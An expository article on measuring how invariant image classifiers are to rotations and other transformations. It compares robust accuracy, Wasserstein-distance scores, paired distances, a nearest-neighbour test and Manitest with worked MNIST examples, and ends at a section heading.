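# Measuring a classifier's invariance to data transformations, and training for it with a Wasserstein-distance penalty

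## What does it mean for a classifier to be invariant to a transformation?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input doesn't change the output. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a quarter-turn, and a rotation-invariant classifier gives the same answer for both versions. Computer vision researchers have pursued this property for decades, but Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that most of this work measures it only indirectly, through accuracy or training loss. In *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) propose a more direct measure, the largest Wasserstein distance between a model's output distributions under any two transformations.

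Handwritten digits make a convenient running example. MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, has ten classes. For each image a neural network computes ten raw class scores, the logits $u_0, \dots, u_9$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_i e^{u_i}}$$

The ten probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1, form the softmax output. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because the exponential function preserves order.

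The transformation set is the list of changes to an input that should not change its label. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used clockwise rotations of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees in its rotation experiments. Most sets include "no change", which here is the rotation of 0 degrees. Choosing the set requires knowledge of the task. For example, *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) notes that a 6 and a 9 become hard to tell apart under large rotations. Data augmentation means training on both the original data and transformed copies, with each copy keeping its original's label.

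Invariance matters for robustness because a deployed classifier's inputs often vary in ways its designers can list in advance. Astronomical objects have no preferred orientation in Roman space telescope images, so the classifier in *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) averages its image features over many rotations of each picture. A household robot or a self-driving car sees objects from new viewpoints and in changing light. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that even CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, misclassifies objects seen from uncommon viewpoints. The paper attributes this partly to the photographs on the internet, which mostly show things upright and well lit. Standard convolutional networks tolerate some changes without special training. In *TASTE* (2026), shifting MNIST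 digits within a larger blank frame left a network's accuracy unchanged, while rotating them lowered it.

### Accuracy and robust accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that receive the correct label. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every transformation in the set. For test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_i$, predicted labels $\hat{y}$ and transformation set $\mathcal{A}$,

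$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(a(x_i)) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A single failure at a single angle costs the whole image. Suppose a network is right on 90% of the images at each of five angles. If it fails on the same images every time, its robust accuracy is 90%; if it fails on a different tenth of them at each angle, its robust accuracy is 50%.

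The gap can be much larger than that. Wang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small and early convolutional network, on upright MNIST digits. It reached an accuracy of 99.2% and a robust accuracy of 28.9%. Since upright is one of the five angles tested, the difference means that LeNet classified 70.3% of the test images correctly when upright but wrongly at some other angle. Augmenting the training data with copies rotated by 60 degrees closed most of the gap, with an accuracy of 99.0% and a robust accuracy of 93.6%. The test also covered 15, 30 and 45 degrees, which were not in the training data.

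Those two figures imply that the augmented network gives the same label at all five angles for between 93.6% and 94.6% of images. It labels 93.6% correctly at every angle, and it might give the same wrong label at every angle to some or all of the 1.0% that it gets wrong when upright. Judged by its labels, this network is close to invariant.

### Labels, outputs and features

Labels discard most of what a classifier computes. Take a digit 1 and, to keep the arithmetic short, a network with only three classes:

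| Image | Logits for 1, 7, 4 | Softmax output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 1 |
| Rotated | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 1 |

The label stays the same after the rotation, but the probability of a 1 drops by more than a third and that of a 7 grows sevenfold. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) proves that the label cannot change if every class probability moves by less than half the gap between the two largest original probabilities. The leading class then loses less than half the gap and any other class gains less than half, so the leading class remains the most probable. The condition holds here because the largest move is 0.362 and half the gap is 0.445. The more confident the original prediction, the further the probabilities can move without changing the label, so a stable label is weak evidence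 that the probabilities are stable.

Real networks can also change their predictions when an image is rotated. In *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020), a slight rotation of a digit 1 cut LeNet's softmax score from 99% to 74%, and at 90 degrees the network called the digit a 7 with a score of 99%. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), LeNet labelled a rotated 1 as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reported a similar result, with 7 in place of 2 over nearly the same range, then 5 again. These demonstrations each use a single image, so they give no error rate. The 2024 paper also argues that a classifier should treat a 1 turned by 60 to 130 degrees as unfamiliar, rather than answer "1" at every angle. Invariance is the right goal only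 for changes that the designer has decided are irrelevant.

"Invariant" can therefore refer to several different things inside the same network. Invariance of the label requires only that the top class stay the same. Invariance of the output vector requires

$$f(a(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A},$$

where $f(x)$ is the whole softmax output. Invariance of the logits asks for slightly more. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so logits of 4, 1, 0 and 14, 11, 10 produce identical softmax outputs. A penalty on logits would count the two as far apart.

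A network's internal features are the numbers that its earlier layers compute and its final layer turns into logits. If the features are invariant, the output must be too, since the final layer receives the same numbers each time. Kvinge and colleagues prove this and also show that the output can be invariant when the features are not. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a construction that shows how. Suppose we take a network whose features are invariant to rotation and append one more feature, such as the angle of the digit's main stroke, that the final layer ignores. The features now change with each rotation, but every prediction stays the same, so no test that uses only the model's outputs could detect the difference.

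A classifier can be invariant and still be useless. For example, one that assigns each digit a probability of 0.1 whatever the image is perfectly invariant. Kvinge and colleagues found a less extreme case when they measured how much softmax outputs varied under rotations in steps of 45 degrees. On a range of datasets, networks with random, untrained weights were more invariant than trained ones, including trained networks with rotation built into their architecture. They suggest the likely reason is that an untrained network barely responds to its input.

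### Equivariance

Some outputs should change when the input does. A segmentation model marks which pixels belong to an object, and if the image turns by 30 degrees the marked region should turn by 30 degrees with it. A model is equivariant if its output changes in a predictable way that corresponds to the change in the input:

$$f(a(x)) = a'(f(x)),$$

where $a'$ is the matching transformation of the output, such as the rotation of the mask. Invariance is the special case in which $a'$ does nothing.

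Equivariant features can be used to produce an invariant output. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) describes an image classifier whose features come in four blocks, one for each quarter-turn. Rotating the image by 90 degrees shifts every block one place, with the last block moving to the front. The sum of the four blocks is therefore the same for all four orientations, and a final layer that used only this sum would be exactly invariant. The paper's main version keeps the blocks separate and weights each one differently, so its predictions can change with orientation.

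They compared this network with ConvNeXt, the standard architecture they had based it on, trained with and without quarter-turn augmentation. They measured the share of predictions that stayed the same after a quarter-turn. They also measured the share of the features' variation under a quarter-turn that a single linear map could explain, which is high when the features change in an orderly way.

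| Network | Predictions unchanged | Feature change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66% | 28% |
| Standard, with rotation augmentation | 90% | 37% |
| Equivariant, blocks kept separate | 69% | 96% |

Augmentation made the predictions far more stable but gave the features only a little more structure. The equivariant network had highly ordered features, but its predictions were hardly more stable than the standard network's. A claim that a network "has learned rotation invariance" could be based on either column, and the two columns rank the networks differently.

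### The Wasserstein-1 distance

Most trained networks can't be expected to satisfy $f(a(x)) = f(x)$ exactly, so a practical measure has to capture the degree of invariance. One way is to compare whole collections of outputs. For example, a network maps $n$ upright images to outputs $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and the same images rotated by 60 degrees to $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each collection is a sample from an output distribution, which is the distribution of the model's outputs on either the original or the transformed data.

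The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. The usual picture is of two piles of earth: the distance is the smallest amount of work, mass times distance carried, that reshapes the first pile into the second. For two samples of $n$ points each, the definition comes down to a matching, a one-to-one assignment of the points of one sample to those of the other:

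$$W_1 = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - v_{\sigma(i)} \rVert$$

Here $\sigma$ runs over all possible matchings, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the chosen distance between individual outputs, for instance the sum of absolute differences between their entries. The factor $1/n$ is the mass of each point. Without it, the formula would give a total instead of an average, and including every image twice would double the result even though the distributions were unchanged. For general distributions, the minimum runs over transport plans, which may split the mass at one point among several destinations. Peyré (2025) shows in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that when the samples are of equal size, some one-to-one matching is always among the best plans, so splitting does not lower the minimum.

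Three points on a line are enough to work it through by hand. Take three images, A, B and C, and record only the probability that the network assigns to the class "1". Upright, the images get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. After rotation the same images get 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. There are six matchings:

| A (0.9) goes to | B (0.6) goes to | C (0.1) goes to | Total distance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.267 |
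| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.467 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.267 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.467 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.400 |

The smallest total distance among the matchings is 0.4, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. For points on a line, sorting both samples and pairing them by rank always gives an optimal matching, so there is no need to list them all. Here that pairs 0.1 with 0.3, 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.8. Other matchings can be equally good. For example, moving the points 1 and 2 onto 2 and 3 takes an average distance of 1 whether both points move by one or the first moves to 3 and the second stays put. Full softmax outputs are vectors with ten entries, which have no such order, so finding an optimal matching requires a search.

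The first row of the table pairs each image with its own rotated copy, and its average distance is 0.267. This is twice the Wasserstein distance, which does not depend on which image produced which output and uses the matching of upright to rotated outputs with the smallest average distance. Here, that matching pairs A's upright output with B's rotated output, and B's upright output with A's rotated output.

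## How does a distance between distributions become an invariance score?

A Wasserstein distance compares two collections of outputs, but a transformation set usually has more than two members. In their 2020 preprint, Wang and colleagues dealt with this by taking the worst pair. Choose two transformations $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$. Apply $a_1$ to every input and collect the network's outputs, which are a sample from the output distribution $Q_{a_1}$. Do the same with $a_2$ to get $Q_{a_2}$, and measure the distance $D$ between the two distributions. Then repeat this for every pair of transformations and keep the largest distance:

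$$I(f) = \sup_{a_1, a_2 \in \mathcal{A}} D\left(Q_{a_1}, Q_{a_2}\right)$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the supremum. For a finite set, this is the largest value. For an infinite set, such as all angles from 0 to 60 degrees, it is the smallest number that no pair's distance exceeds. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the output distribution is the same under every transformation.

Five rotations make ten pairs. If $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, comparing the upright outputs with each of the other four sets is enough for a rough answer, because Wasserstein distances satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, the distance between the 30-degree and 60-degree outputs is at most the sum of their distances from the upright outputs. If every rotated distribution lies within 0.1 of the upright one, no two can be more than 0.2 apart.

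The score uses the largest distance rather than the average because good results at several angles could mask a bad result at one. Robust accuracy also measures the worst case, but it uses the worst transformation for each image, while the score uses a single pair of transformations for the whole dataset.

### Why the Wasserstein distance?

Any distance between distributions could serve as $D$. Wang and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance for its "favorable properties", citing a textbook and one figure. The figure comes from Cuturi and Doucet's *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2013), which is about averaging distributions. Cuturi and Doucet treated each of 30 artificial images of two nested ellipses as a distribution of ink over a grid, then averaged the distributions in several ways. Most of the averages were hardly recognisable, but the one based on the Wasserstein-2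 distance, which squares the distances that mass travels, kept the shape of two nested ellipses. This shows that transport distances take account of where the mass lies, but it is not direct evidence that a small distance between output distributions means a classifier is invariant.

Cuturi and Doucet also give a reason that applies more directly to classifier outputs. The usual ways of comparing distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, break down on samples. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a list of possible values $z$,

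$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

If $P$ gives some value a positive probability and $Q$ gives it none, the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose that one network assigns a probability of 0.90 to the class "1" for every upright image and 0.89 for every rotated one, while a second network assigns 0.90 and 0.10 respectively. For both networks, the two distributions have no values in common, so the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.01 for the first network and 0.80 for the second.

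Real outputs nearly always behave like this example, because they are vectors of real numbers, and an upright image and a rotated one almost never produce exactly the same vector. Replacing each point with a small smooth bump can make the two samples overlap, but the width of the bumps has to be chosen. The Wasserstein distance needs only a distance between individual outputs.

The KL divergence between two individual softmax outputs is a different calculation, and it is always finite because softmax gives every class a positive probability. One of the consistency penalties that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022 uses this calculation to compare the outputs for each image and its transformed copy.

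### Inputs, outputs and single predictions

Researchers use Wasserstein distances to study invariance in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because their formulas look similar.

One option is to compare the data before and after the transformation, without using a classifier. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, call data approximately invariant if a transformed input $gX$ has nearly the same distribution as the original $X$. Photographs of cats roughly satisfy this for left-right flips, since cats face both ways. MNIST digits don't satisfy it for rotations of 60 degrees, since nearly all the originals are upright. Chen and colleagues work with groups of transformations, which are sets where combining or undoing members always gives another member. The four quarter-turns form a group, but rotations by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees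 do not, because turning by 45 and then 60 degrees gives 105, which is not in the set.

They use the distance to work out what data augmentation costs. Averaging over transformations makes training less sensitive to which examples happened to be in the sample, but it also introduces a bias if the transformed data look different from the originals. Their bound on the resulting loss contains the term

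$$2 \, \lVert L \rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}} \; \mathbb{E}_g \, W_1(X, gX),$$

where $\lVert L \rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the input changes, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is an average over the group. The distance $W_1(X, gX)$ is a property of the dataset and the transformations, so it is the same for every network.

Wang and colleagues' score compares output distributions over a whole dataset, so it depends on the network as well as the data. Chen and colleagues use a closely related quantity in one of their lemmas, the average over the group of $W_1(f(gX), f(X))$ for a general function $f$. If a network's output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input, the distance between the output distributions is at most $L$ times the distance between the input distributions. The output distance gives no similar bound on the input distance, since a network with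 a constant output has an output distance of 0 on any data.

It is also possible to compare two predictions for a single input. A classifier's prediction for one patient is itself a probability distribution, over the labels "dies" and "survives". Bahadori and Price (2019), in *Discovering Invariances in Healthcare Neural Networks*, measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between the prediction for a patient's record $x$ and the prediction for a transformed record $T(x)$. With two labels placed a distance of 1 apart, the only way to turn one prediction into the other is to move the difference in probability across, so

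$$W_1 = |f(x) - f(T(x))|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of death. The same formula holds if the model predicts a single number with certainty, or a normal distribution whose variance never changes. With more than two labels, all at a distance of 1 from each other, the Wasserstein distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two softmax outputs.

Bahadori and Price start from a trained network and search for transformations it is already invariant to. They train $T$ to keep the average of $|f(x) - f(T(x))|$ over patients small while making the transformed record as different as possible from the original. In their experiments on hospital mortality, they set limits of 0.05 on the Wasserstein distance and 0.5 on the similarity between the records.

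Bahadori and Price compute the distance for each patient and then average the distances, so their measure is a paired distance, the average distance between the output for each input and the output for its own transformed copy. For the three images in the previous section, this measure gives 0.267, twice the distance between the output distributions.

### Two images that swap outputs

The gap can be far wider than a factor of two. For example, a network with two classes, "1" and "7", might be tested on one image of each. When the images are upright, the softmax output is (0.9, 0.1) for the 1 and (0.1, 0.9) for the 7, so both predictions are right. The rotation swaps these outputs, so the 1 gets (0.1, 0.9) and the 7 gets (0.9, 0.1).

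The two collections of outputs contain the same two vectors, so no mass has to move and the Wasserstein distance is 0. But each image's own output moves by $|0.9 - 0.1| + |0.1 - 0.9| = 1.6$ in $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. The average paired distance is therefore also 1.6, and the maximum for two softmax outputs is 2. The network gets a perfect invariance score even though both predictions flip and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

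The formula therefore measures something other than what Wang and colleagues set out to measure. In their 2022 paper, they explain the score by transforming a single sample in two ways and considering the distance between the results, which is a paired distance. But they then define the score by comparing distributions, which don't show which output came from which image.

Swaps also happen naturally wherever a transformation is a true symmetry of the data. For example, a large collection of galaxy images has the same distribution before and after a quarter-turn. If $gX$ and $X$ have the same distribution, then so do $f(gX)$ and $f(X)$ for any function $f$, so every classifier scores 0, apart from sampling error. A classifier might sort galaxies by whether their long axis is closer to vertical or horizontal. A quarter-turn would change its answer for every galaxy, but about half of the galaxies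 would fall into each group both before and after. The score can distinguish between classifiers only if the transformation changes the distribution of the data, as rotating upright digits does.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, found the same difficulty in causal inference, where the question is whether an outcome would have been the same if another variable had been different. They distinguish between an outcome that stays the same in every individual case and one whose distribution stays the same. In their counterexample, a variable $Z$ is 0 or 1, a hidden coin toss $U$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The outcome equals $U$ if we set $Z$ to 0, and $1 - U$ if we set $Z$ to 1. It is 1 half the time for either value of $Z$, but changing $Z$ changes the outcome in every case.

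Their formulas also show that equal distributions limit how many individual outcomes can change when one outcome is more common than the other. If 90% of binary outcomes are 1 in both situations, at most 20% of cases can differ between them, because a case that differs must be 0 in one of the situations and only 10% are 0 in each. With an even split, all cases can differ. The score therefore guarantees least about individual labels on a dataset with balanced classes, such as a test set with equal numbers of each digit.

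### Paired distance is never below Wasserstein distance

The error can only go one way. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the outputs under one transformation and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ the outputs for the same images under another. Then

$$W_1 = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - v_{\sigma(i)} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - v_i \rVert$$

The right-hand side is the paired distance, which is the cost of matching each output to the other output for the same image. The minimum cost over all matchings cannot exceed the cost of this one. The proof for full distributions is the same, with "transport plan" in place of "matching". Since the inequality holds for each pair of transformations, it also holds for the largest value over all pairs.

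A small paired distance therefore guarantees a small invariance score, but the paired distance can still be large when the score is small. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) similarly warns that a bound on the Wasserstein distance between two sequences of vectors, treated as unordered collections, does not directly bound the distance between them position by position.

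The inequality is useful in its own right, because any convenient pairing gives an upper bound on a Wasserstein distance. *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) applies it to the inputs of a network that learns to calculate means. The proof pairs each training input of four numbers with a test input in which all four are larger by $i$, which gives a bound proportional to $i$. The two sides of the inequality are equal when no other pairing gives a smaller distance than the natural one. Wang and colleagues assume this so that they can replace the Wasserstein distance with a paired distance.

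A small score guarantees only that averages change little. If $D$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance based on $\ell_1$, the average probability that the network gives to any one class cannot change by more than the score. That would be useful to someone who wanted to estimate what share of a batch of images were 7s but didn't need to know which ones.

Some evidence on the size of the gap in trained networks comes from Tarantino, Auricchio and Giudici (2026), in *I-SAFE*. For models whose output is a single number, they define a coherence score

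$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\min_\sigma \sum_i (u_i - v_{\sigma(i)})^2}{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}},$$

which is 1 minus the ratio of the Wasserstein-2 distance to the corresponding paired distance. It is 0 if the natural matching is already the cheapest and 1 if the outputs have merely changed places. For the three images above, the smallest sum of squares is 0.06 and the paired sum is 0.24, so the ratio is 0.5 and the score is also 0.5.

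Tarantino and colleagues applied this to three networks that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. They masked amino acids in the protein's binding pocket or substituted similar ones, then compared the outputs before and after. The scores were 0.443, 0.512 and 0.768, so the Wasserstein distance was about 56%, 49% and 23% of the paired distance. The three networks predicted binding about equally well. These percentages may not apply to image classifiers, because altering a binding pocket may change the right answer, while rotating a digit slightly does not. They do show that individual outputs in real networks can change much more than the distribution of outputs does.

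### Scoring each class separately

An obvious fix is to group the images by true label, compute the distance between each group's output distributions under the two transformations, and average the results. In the swap example, the "1" class and the "7" class each contain one image, so no outputs can be swapped within a class, and both class distances are 1.6. Wang and colleagues' 2022 test of invariance also works one class at a time, but it counts nearest neighbours instead of measuring a distance between distributions.

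The class distance still doesn't detect when images of the same class swap outputs. Suppose both images are 1s, and the network gives (0.9, 0.1) to one and (0.1, 0.9) to the other before the rotation, then swaps these outputs after it. Accuracy is 50% at both angles and the class distance is 0, but both predicted labels flip, so each image is misclassified at one angle and robust accuracy is 0%.

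| What the network does | Wasserstein, all images | Wasserstein, within classes | Paired distance | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the outputs of a 1 and a 7 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Both |
| Swaps the outputs of two 1s | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | Both |
| Gives every image the same output | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The overall distance is at most the class-by-class distance, which is at most the paired distance, if the average over classes weights each class in proportion to its number of images. The overall distance is a minimum over all matchings. The class-by-class distance allows only matchings that stay within a class, so its minimum can't be lower. The paired distance allows only one matching. Dividing the data into ever smaller groups moves the score from the overall distance towards the paired distance, which it equals when every group holds a single image.

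For an accurate classifier, the class-by-class score is much more informative than the overall one. Suppose the class-by-class score for the 1s is 0 and the network labels 99% of the upright 1s correctly. The output distributions for upright and rotated 1s are identical, so the network also labels 99% of the rotated 1s correctly. At least 98% of the 1s are therefore labeled correctly both times, and at most 2% can change label. The probabilities are less constrained. Two 1s with outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) could swap outputs at every rotation, giving a paired distance of 0.6 without changing either label.

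### Constant outputs and the scale of the logits

The last row of the table shows the useless but perfectly invariant classifier from the previous section. None of the three distances can show that it is useless. Wang and colleagues noticed the same danger in training, where a penalty with too much weight pushes the network towards mapping every sample to the same output.

Multiplying all of a network's logits by one tenth also moves it part of the way towards that solution, without changing any prediction. The largest logit is still the largest, but every distance between logits shrinks to a tenth, and so does the score. In the earlier example of a rotated 1, the upright and rotated logits are 2.5 apart in $\ell_1$ distance. Multiplying them by one tenth reduces the distance to 0.25, while multiplying them by ten increases it to 25. Comparing two networks by this score on their logits may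 therefore show only which of them has larger logits.

Wang and colleagues define the Wasserstein score on softmax outputs, which gives it a fixed range. Two probability vectors are at most 2 apart in $\ell_1$ distance, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions of such vectors is also at most 2, and dividing the score by 2 would have put it between 0 and 1. In the 2022 version, however, they turned to the nearest-neighbour test because the score's values "are not bounded". That objection is right for logits, to which they applied most of their penalties, and for the formula in their appendix, which adds up the distances without dividing by $n$ and so grows with the size of the dataset.

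However, a fixed range doesn't remove the problem of scale. Averaging each softmax output with the uniform distribution halves every distance between outputs. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and the distance between them falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The score also halves, even though the predicted labels don't change. A network can therefore look more invariant just because it is less confident.

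Tarantino and colleagues' ratio avoids this, since multiplying every output by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally. But it can't replace the invariance score. If a rotation lowers the probability of a "1" by 0.3 for every image, the outputs keep their order, so the natural matching is optimal and the coherence score is 0. The score would also be 0 if the rotation lowered every probability by 0.001.

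## How is invariance measured on a real model, and do the measures agree?

Training for invariance can reduce accuracy, so Wang and colleagues wanted to compare each network's accuracy, robust accuracy and invariance. The first two lie between 0 and 1, but a Wasserstein distance between logits has no upper limit. In 2022 they therefore replaced the Wasserstein score with a nearest-neighbour test, which counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours in output space are its own transformed copies. Higher scores on this test mean greater invariance, the reverse of the Wasserstein score.

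### The nearest-neighbour test

The test takes one class at a time. For the digit 3 and the five rotations, the steps are:

1. Collect every test image of a 3.
2. Rotate each one by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, and pool the results. A thousand 3s make a pool of 5,000 images.
3. Choose an original image $x$ and let $T$ be the set of its $t = 5$ copies, one of which is the unrotated image itself.
4. Compute the $\ell_1$ distance between the network's output for $x$ and its output for each image in the pool.
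5. Let $K$ be the five images with the smallest distances.
6. Give $x$ the score $|T \cap K| / |T|$, the share of its copies that are among its nearest neighbours.
7. Average the scores of all the 3s, repeat the process for the other digits, and average the ten results.

If the transformation set includes "no change", then $x$ is in the pool at a distance of 0 from itself. It belongs to both $T$ and $K$, so its score can't fall below $1/t$ unless other images tie with it. The minimum score is 0.2 for five rotations and about 0.167 for the six contrast changes that Wang and colleagues used. They write that the neighbours of $x$ come from "other samples", which would exclude $x$ and limit scores with five transformations to 0.8. But they report several scores of 100% for a set of five texture changes, so the published scores must count $x$ as its own neighbour.

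The floor makes low scores look better than they are. LeNet trained only on upright digits scored 20.6% on rotations, so on average 1.03 of the five copies were among the five nearest neighbours. One of those is the image itself, so almost none of the rotated copies were among the neighbours.

Multiplying every output by the same positive number does not change the order of the distances, so the score stays the same. This avoids one weakness of the Wasserstein score, which shrinks when a network becomes less confident.

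### Movement relative to the gaps between images

The drawback is that the score depends on where the other images are. A small example has two images of the same digit, three transformations (the first is "no change"), and a network that outputs a single number.

| | Outputs for image A | Outputs for image B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images far apart | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1 |
| Images close together | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.5 |

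In the first row, the three outputs nearest to A's original output of 0 are all A's, and the same holds for B. In the second row, the three nearest to 0 are 0, 0.05 and 0.1, of which two are A's, so A scores 2/3. The three nearest to B's original output of 0.05 are that output and A's 0 and 0.1, so B scores 1/3. The average is 0.5.

Neither image's outputs became more spread out. They cover a range of 0.2 in both rows, and the Wasserstein score is also 0.2 in both. The nearest-neighbour score fell by half because B moved closer to A. (Wang and colleagues' pseudocode scores only the original images, as here. Their written description scores every transformed copy too, which gives 0.44 for the second row.)

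This matters especially for good classifiers. A network that recognises 3s with near certainty gives them all almost the same softmax output, so a tiny movement is enough to change which images are neighbours. The score also depends on the size of the test set. Adding images can push a copy out of another image's list of neighbours but never bring one in, so a network may score lower with a thousand images per class than with a hundred.

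In the extreme case, a classifier's output is constant, so every distance is 0 and the choice of neighbours is arbitrary. If the software breaks ties at random, the expected score is 1 divided by the number of images in the class, or 0.001 for a thousand 3s. A perfectly invariant classifier then gets nearly the worst possible score. The score is therefore useful for detecting a network that has stopped responding to its input, which none of the distances in the previous section could do. But a high score also requires the network to distinguish one 3 from another, which a digit classifier doesn't need to do.

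Wang and colleagues note that using a different distance between outputs changes the scores but barely changes the ranking of the methods they compared. All these scores would still depend on the gaps between images.

### High robust accuracy with a low invariance score

The contrast experiment shows how far the new score can differ from robust accuracy. Its six transformations take either the image or its negative and leave the pixel values unchanged, divide them by two, or divide them by four. With plain augmentation, LeNet trained on the original images and their full-strength negatives, without a consistency penalty. The table compares this network with some of the others on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The others include ResNet18, a larger convolutional network.

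| Test | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, contrast | Originals only | 99.2 | 26.0 | 20.7 |
| MNIST, contrast | Plain augmentation | 98.9 | 95.4 | 37.5 |
| MNIST, texture | Originals only | 99.2 | 98.3 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, texture | Plain augmentation | 86.3 | 76.5 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | Originals only | 88.5 | 15.3 | 47.3 |

The augmented LeNet labelled 95.4% of digits correctly in all six versions. But its invariance score of 37.5% means that, on average, only 1.25 of the five altered copies were among an image's six nearest neighbours. In the last row, ResNet18 was right at all five angles for only 15.3% of photographs, but its invariance score was higher than the augmented LeNet's.

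Wang and colleagues conclude that high robust accuracy does not guarantee a high invariance score, or the reverse. Their results support this, but the 37.5% score has two possible explanations. The network's outputs may have changed a lot with contrast while the labels stayed the same, or changed very little in a space where all the 3s were already crowded together. A paired distance for the same network would help distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity affects their ranking of consistency penalties, which relies partly on this score.

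### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Any measure of invariance needs some way to decide whether a change is large. The nearest-neighbour test uses the gaps between images, but an older approach uses the point at which the label changes. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, score a classifier on an image $I$ by the smallest transformation $\tau$ that gives it a different label:

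$$\Delta(I) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\lVert I \rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(I_\tau) \neq \hat{y}(I)$$

Here $e$ is the transformation that changes nothing, $I_\tau$ is the transformed image, and $\lVert I \rVert$ is the overall size of the pixel values in $I$. The classifier's score is the average over images, and larger is better.

The distance $d$ has to put rotations, shifts and changes of size on one scale. Fawzi and Frossard add up the small pixel differences along a continuous path from one image to the other, and take the shortest such path. Comparing only the first and last images doesn't work well, because once a small object has moved clear of its old position, moving it further adds nothing to the pixel difference. Their algorithm searches a grid of transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9 degrees for rotations. It starts from the original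 image, classifies transformed images in order of increasing distance, and stops when the label changes.

Manitest uses only the classifier's labels, so it works for any kind of classifier. It requires a continuous family of transformations, so it can't be used with a short list of contrast changes. The family must also have few parameters, because the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with their number. The score doesn't measure how the probabilities change before the label does. It also starts from the predicted label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer at every angle looks highly invariant.

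Fawzi and Frossard found that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance, and that deeper convolutional networks were more invariant than shallower ones. Augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training data, greatly increased invariance. On handwritten digits, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) trained with augmentation was more invariant than convolutional networks trained without it.

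ManiFool, a 2018 method by Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, looks for the same kind of transformation in larger networks. It follows the network's gradients towards a change of label instead of searching a grid, so the transformation it finds is small but may not be the smallest.

### Variance over transformed copies

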